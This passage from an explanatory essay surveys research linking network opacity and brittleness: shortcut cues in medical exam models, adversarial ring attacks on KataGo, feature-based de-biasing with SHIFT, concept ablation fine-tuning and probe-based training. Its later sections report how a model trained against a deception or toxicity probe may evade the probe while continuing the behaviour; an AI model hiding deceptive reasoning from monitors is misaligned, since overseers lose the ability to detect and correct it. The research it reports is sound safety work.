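A network's performance can also drop within the same hospital. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, report that a COVID-19 network had an AUC of 0.76 on its original test set. On a second set of patients from the same institution, many of whom arrived later in the pandemic, its AUC was 0.67. Patients, treatments and the virus had all changed by then, so a drop like this need not involve a shortcut.

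### Medical questions with the clues removed

Language models that answer medical exam questions are harder to inspect, because the people who test them often have no access to the weights, but testers can still alter the questions. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) took questions with images, withheld the images and then shuffled the answer options. Shuffling lowered GPT-5's score by 5.7 percentage points, o3's by 6.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's by 4.0. Because shuffling doesn't change what the options mean, part of the scores before shuffling probably came from the options' positions. When the models could see the images, shuffling lowered their scores less.

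A harsher test replaced each image with one that matched a wrong option and left the text unchanged. A doctor looking at the new image would change her answer, but the models often did not, and their accuracy fell by more than 30 points.

*MedQA-MM* (2026) looks for the specific cues that models exploit in six sets of medical questions with images. One cue is a noticeable difference in length between the right answer and the wrong ones. When the researchers rewrote 306 questions to remove such differences, accuracy fell by 6.6 points. Removing conspicuous wording from the wrong options lowered it by 3.5 points, and removing words about position lowered it by 4.8. The last two results come from only 101 questions each, so each drop reflects a change in just a few answers.

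According to the MedQA-MM paper, models may still use the images, but an exam score alone cannot show whether a correct answer came from the image or from the wording. Opacity matters here in the way the inspection claim describes. An examiner could check a readable model to see which route had led to the answer, but with an opaque one she has to rewrite the exam and see how the score changes. The losses from rewriting and shuffling are also fairly small, much smaller than the loss an irrelevant sentence caused in older reading tests.

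### Circular groups in Go

All the systems so far had learned from limited or flawed data, which could explain their faults. That explanation does not apply to programs that play the board game Go, which generate their own data by playing millions of games against themselves. The best of these programs are far stronger than any person.

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid and capture groups of stones by surrounding them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public. Training it took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, and it won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, even when KataGo was playing at a superhuman level. It was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs.

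The attacker won by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing it. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning was typically above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture. The misjudgement was repeatable. A Go expert on the research team learned the method from the game records and used it to win over 90% of his games against a highly ranked KataGo program online. The method also worked, less reliably, against other Go programs.

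KataGo is close to the kind of system Saba recommends. Its network evaluates positions, while a separate search procedure applies the rules of the game and looks ahead, so the network is only a pattern-recognising module in a larger system. The search helped, but even when KataGo examined ten million positions for every move, the attacker won 72% of 50 games. The search uses the network's evaluations to choose which lines of play to follow, so if the network detects no danger to the ring, the search is unlikely to follow the lines that threaten it.

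Researchers know less about the cause than about the symptom. Wang and colleagues compared KataGo's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, which completed the ring in one of them. The activity was similar up to layer 25, but a few groups of neurons in layer 26 responded very differently. Later training against the attack changed the same groups. These findings show where to look, but they do not explain what the network computes there or why it goes wrong.

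KataGo's developer suggested that convolution caused the weakness. A convolutional network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, so it might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe that fails on a large ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested this idea by training a Go program around a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The program played at about the level of top professionals but had the same weakness, losing 78% of its games to a newly trained attacker. The researchers now suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against itself faces an opponent that makes the same mistake and so doesn't exploit it.

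KataGo seems to lack a general concept of a ring, which amateurs pick up easily. To that extent, the Go case supports Saba's view of brittleness, but nobody has shown that the same gap makes KataGo hard to interpret.

KataGo's developers tried to repair the fault by adding positions with rings to its training, and the original attacker soon stopped winning. Researchers then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring. Tseng and colleagues went through nine rounds of attack and defence. The final version of KataGo beat nearly all the earlier attackers most of the time. Yet a new attacker, trained with less than 5% of the computing power used for the defender, won 81% of games against it at a moderate level of search. That attacker won only 4% when the defender searched eight times as many positions, so the training had helped, though a different attacker did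 better against deep search.

These rings all look much the same to a person, and so does the defence against them. The program evidently learned about the particular rings in its training rather than rings in general. This is a problem for an optimistic version of the inspection claim, in which people can correct a fault once they see it. People could describe this fault in a sentence and teach it to beginners, but they could not train it away and had no means of putting their description into the network.

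### Removing a gender cue from a classifier

Every example so far became known because a system failed. Opaque networks that work safely rarely get reported, so a collection of failures cannot show that opacity and brittleness usually go together, or why. A more useful test is to edit one network based on what people can interpret in it and measure what changes.

Marks and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, did this with a classifier that reads short professional biographies and decides whether the person is a nurse or a professor. They trained it only on male professors and female nurses, so a rule based on gender fitted the training data as well as one based on profession. The even numbers in Marcus's experiment also fitted two rules equally well. The test set contained equal numbers of male nurses, female nurses, male professors and female professors.

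Their method has four steps:

- With sparse autoencoders, find the features inside the language model that contribute most to the classifier's answers.
- Have a person look at the texts that activate each feature and decide whether it is relevant to profession.
- Set the irrelevant features to zero.
- Optionally, retrain the classifier on the original data with those features still missing.

The search found 67 features, and the researchers judged 55 of them irrelevant, for example because they promoted words associated with women. They used no further labelled biographies. The table shows each version's accuracy at predicting profession in the test set, how often its answers matched gender (50% would mean no connection), and its lowest accuracy among the four groups.

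| Version of the classifier | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| A concept bottleneck method | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| Irrelevant features removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Irrelevant features removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on the balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The original classifier was mostly detecting gender. After the edit and retraining, it did about as well as a classifier trained on balanced data, which was the researchers' ideal. They had also planned to edit individual neurons, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them. Even when they used the balanced data to pick the 55 neurons that mattered most for gender, accuracy reached only 75.5%. The language model, Pythia-70M, is tiny by current standards, and its neurons may be less readable than those Arora and colleagues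 studied in Llama.

This result strongly supports the inspection claim. The classifier became less brittle only when people acted on what they had learned from reading its features. The result offers little support for the common-cause claim, because the researchers did not measure whether editing the classifier also made it easier to understand.

### Would deleting "she" have done as well?

The post *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios probes* challenges the method, called SHIFT, by testing an alternative that requires no feature interpretation. The alternative deletes pronouns and titles such as "Mr" and "Mrs" from the biographies in the Bias in Bios dataset, then trains a new classifier on the remaining text. This classifier scored 93.7% overall and 89.2% for the worst group.

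The comparison slightly favours word deletion, because that classifier read an earlier layer of the language model. At the layer that Marks and colleagues used, deleting words gave 86.5%. The post also reports results for removing two subsets of the original method's 55 features separately. Ten of the features came from the model's first step, which represents each word or piece of a word separately, before the model combines them. Removing only those ten gave 85.6% overall and 72.3% for the worst group. Removing only the other 45 gave 84% overall, but only 58.5% for the worst group. Most of the benefit for the worst group seems to have come from features that did little more than detect gendered words.

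One reply to the post accepts that the simple method does as well on this task and that the original method might therefore fail wherever word deletion fails. But it also points out that deleting the right words requires already knowing that gender is the problem, whereas with the original method, a person reading through a list of features may notice a cue that nobody suspected. This would have been very useful with the chest X-rays. The gender test cannot show whether people find unsuspected cues this way in practice, because the researchers chose the cue themselves.

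Later work has extended the test to bigger models without making it harder. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeats it on Gemma-2-9B, which is more than a hundred times the size of Pythia-70M. There, a much faster method of finding the features did about as well as the original, with fewer features. The approach now takes less computation, but word deletion would presumably still be a strong competitor.

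There is also a limit to what this approach can remove. Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) point out in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* that a sparse autoencoder may not contain a feature for the unwanted concept, in which case there is nothing to switch off. Their survey also lists poor performance under distribution shift as a weakness of methods that study a network's internals, so the methods used to find brittleness can themselves be brittle.

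### Blocking a concept during training

Marks and colleagues edited a classifier that had already learned the wrong rule. Helena Casademunt and colleagues proposed in 2025 to step in earlier, with a method they called concept ablation fine-tuning. Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a narrower set of examples. The researchers first look for directions in the model's activity that stand for a concept they do not want it to use. Then, throughout fine-tuning, they remove that part of the activity:

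h′ = h − (h · v)v

Here h is the activity of a layer, and v is a unit vector representing the unwanted concept. The product h · v measures how far h extends along v. Subtracting that multiple of v from h removes the component along v and leaves the rest of h unchanged. Because the model cannot use the concept during training, it has to reduce its errors in some other way.

Their most striking test addressed a side effect of fine-tuning in which language models that learn to write insecure code may also start to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Ablation reduced such answers about tenfold compared with ordinary fine-tuning, without adding to or changing the training data, and the model learned the coding task just as well. Here too, people had to recognise the harmful directions before they could block them, so the gain depended on how much of the model they could interpret.

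In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, a co-author of that study writes only that the technique seems to work to some extent. The post also explains when it should work. Gradient descent usually takes the easiest way to reduce errors. If the model can do well only by using the blocked concept, training will continue until the model gets around the block. If another solution is available, the block works as long as getting around it is harder than switching to that solution.

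The nurses and professors are a favourable case because profession fits the training labels as well as gender does, so a classifier that cannot use gender can use profession and fit them equally well. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI* describes an unfavourable case. Suppose a model learns arithmetic from worked examples in which the writer talks like a pirate, and the engineers want it to learn only the arithmetic. They might delete the pirate direction from each update to the weights. But the model still has to predict the pirate's next word, and arithmetic does not help with that. Goodfire concedes that this simple deletion fails because the model learns another way to represent pirate talk.

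KataGo's rings may belong somewhere in between. A correct way to judge them exists, but a rule that works only for the latest kind of ring also succeeds in training and is apparently easier to learn.

### Does training on a readout spoil it?

The pirate example raises a broader worry about using interpretability tools in training at all. The post *goodfire and training on interpretability* restates a warning known among AI safety researchers as "the most forbidden technique". Suppose a probe detects deceptive reasoning in a model's activity, and the developers penalise the model whenever the probe responds. The model could stop reasoning deceptively, or it could continue in a form that the probe misses. Either change would avoid the penalty. In the second case, the developers would see no sign of deception and could no longer rely on the probe to detect it.

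If opacity and brittleness share a cause, we would expect repairing either fault to help with the other. But if the critics are right, some repairs would improve a network's behaviour in the cases that developers check while making the network harder to interpret, which would be hard to reconcile with a common cause.

Goodfire accepts that naive versions of such training have this problem, but says that fairly simple changes avoid it. It sums up its approach as "not fighting backprop", meaning that engineers should redirect what the model learns instead of pushing against it. In its main example, which aimed to stop a model from making things up, Goodfire ran the probe on a frozen copy of the model and used the result as a reward for the model in training. Because the copy never changes, the trained model cannot improve its reward just by rearranging its own internal activity, but it can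 still learn to write text that misleads the copy.

Goodfire reports that the method reduced invented claims and kept working over billions of tokens of training. The probe, which had learned to detect invented claims in the frozen model, could still detect them in the trained one. These are the company's own results on a product it hopes to develop. People can check invented claims against the facts, but deceptive reasoning, which the critics fear most, would be harder to check.

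Goodfire's other answer is to train with the tools that need fewer resources and save the more demanding ones for a final examination, much as engineers hold back test data. The company admits that the most successful tools share an assumption about how networks represent things. A model that had learned to evade one of them might therefore evade the others.

An independent experiment partly supports both sides. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) compares two ways of training a language model against a probe for toxic language. In the first, the model learned to imitate toxic text, with the probe's score added as a penalty. The model partly evaded the probe and still became more toxic, and the penalty slowed the increase only modestly, no better than simpler methods did. In the second, the model learned to prefer one response to another, and the original probe kept working.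 In both cases, a new probe trained afterwards could detect toxicity with high accuracy, so the information was still readable, though it may have moved.

A researcher who co-wrote the concept ablation study expects much the same from frozen probes, but is more worried about retraining the probe about every hundred steps. Each new probe would close off another way of representing the concept, and the model might eventually have none left that a probe could find. Critics in the comments reply that developers will adopt whatever works and assume it hides nothing unless somebody proves otherwise. These critics would prefer to see proof before developers adopt a method.

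The toxicity experiment also shows how hard that proof would be. The researchers could not tell whether the model trained on preferences had stopped representing toxic content internally or had only stopped including it in its answers. A probe that still works is evidence that the model remains readable, but if it still finds toxic content inside a model whose answers are polite, the training may have changed the model less than those answers suggest.
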